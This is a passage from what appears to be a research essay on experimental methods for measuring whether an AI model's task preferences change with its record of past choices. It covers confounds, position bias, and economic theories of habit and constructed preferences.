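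An ordinary running session provides only the 75% figure. An analyst who ignored lasting preferences would estimate the record's effect as 1.11, more than twice the true 0.5. The assigned choices give an estimate of 0.32, which is too low because the calculation mixes pairs with opposite preferences. Fitting a separate lasting preference for each pair would recover 0.5.

In this example, showing the record adds 7 points after a free choice and 8 after an assigned task, although the act of choosing has no effect of its own. A small difference between the two increases is therefore not evidence that freely chosen tasks affect a model differently from assigned ones.

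A language model with fixed weights has no information about how its record came about except what is in its context. If an assigned record matches a freely chosen one word for word, including any reasoning left in the context, the model's next choice has the same probabilities in both cases. Any difference between the rows must come from the wording of the records or from which tasks the model tends to choose.

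Other agents need a different kind of assignment. If an agent has an energy need, adding a meal to its log doesn't change its energy, so the experimenter has to change the energy level itself or make the agent eat. For a model that changes through retraining, the experimenter has to put the assigned outputs into its training data.

The shown and hidden prompts should also differ only in whether the model can see its earlier choices. Foster introduced the list of those choices with a sentence telling the model that it was making a sequence of decisions. A hidden condition should keep such a sentence and mask only the choices, since knowing about the sequence could itself encourage the model to vary what it picks.

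A preference model must also account for the order in which options are listed. In one of Foster's two-action games, Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action received exactly half the choices, but only because Foster had listed each one first half the time. An analyst who looked only at the totals would think Gemma was indifferent or choosing at random.

### Three views of what the choices measure

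Even if these experiments show that a model avoids coding tasks after doing many of them, and that neither beliefs nor instructions explain it, there are still three views of what has happened to its preferences.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes stay fixed while accumulated stocks, such as experience, change how rewarding an activity is. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music builds up an ability to appreciate it, so each further hour becomes more rewarding. On this view, a model that values coding differently after doing a lot of it has the same preferences as before, because those preferences already covered how it would value coding at that level of experience. The best argument for this view is that an analyst who can't appeal to a change of taste has to name a stock, measure it, and say how it builds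 up and fades. But adding the history to the state (state augmentation) can turn any history-dependent utility into a fixed one, so the view makes testable predictions only if the analyst restricts what the stock can be.

Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Robert Pollak, who wrote about habits in the early 1970s, modeled past consumption as changing tastes themselves. Their approach suits agents that choose by their present tastes without considering how the choice will affect later ones. It also makes it easier to see when earlier and later preferences conflict. The habit-forming bandit agent valued A and B equally at first, so a bonus of 0.1 would have made it choose B. Once it has settled on A, it needs a bonus of more than 3 to switch. Anyone who wants to give the agent what it prefers has to decide which preference counts, even if both are described as one fixed taste with different stocks.

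The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people's answers depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options, and conclude that asking is itself an intervention. Khan et al. (2025) raised a related doubt about language models, whose answers to questions about values changed with the format. The best argument that preferences are constructed in this way is that if two reasonable ways of asking give opposite rankings in fresh sessions, there is no single ranking for history to change.

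*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen et al., 2026) provides evidence on both sides, though from self-descriptions rather than choices. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini played therapy clients. Removing the conversation history changed how often themes such as punishment and constraint appeared by only 0.13 standard deviations (95% CI −0.15 to 0.41). The therapist's style mattered far more. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire reached the moderate or severe human range in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a cognitive one and none with a neutral one. The scores seem to depend on how the researchers asked, but the recurring themes suggest that the models do not make up everything on the spot.

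Running the two-by-two design in two formats would test the third view. In one, the model would choose between coding and another task. In the other, it would state how many credits it would accept to do each. If a record of coding lowered the value of coding by a similar amount in both formats, a stock would describe the change well. If the record made the model avoid coding when choosing but accept fewer credits to do it, no single stock of coding could explain both answers.
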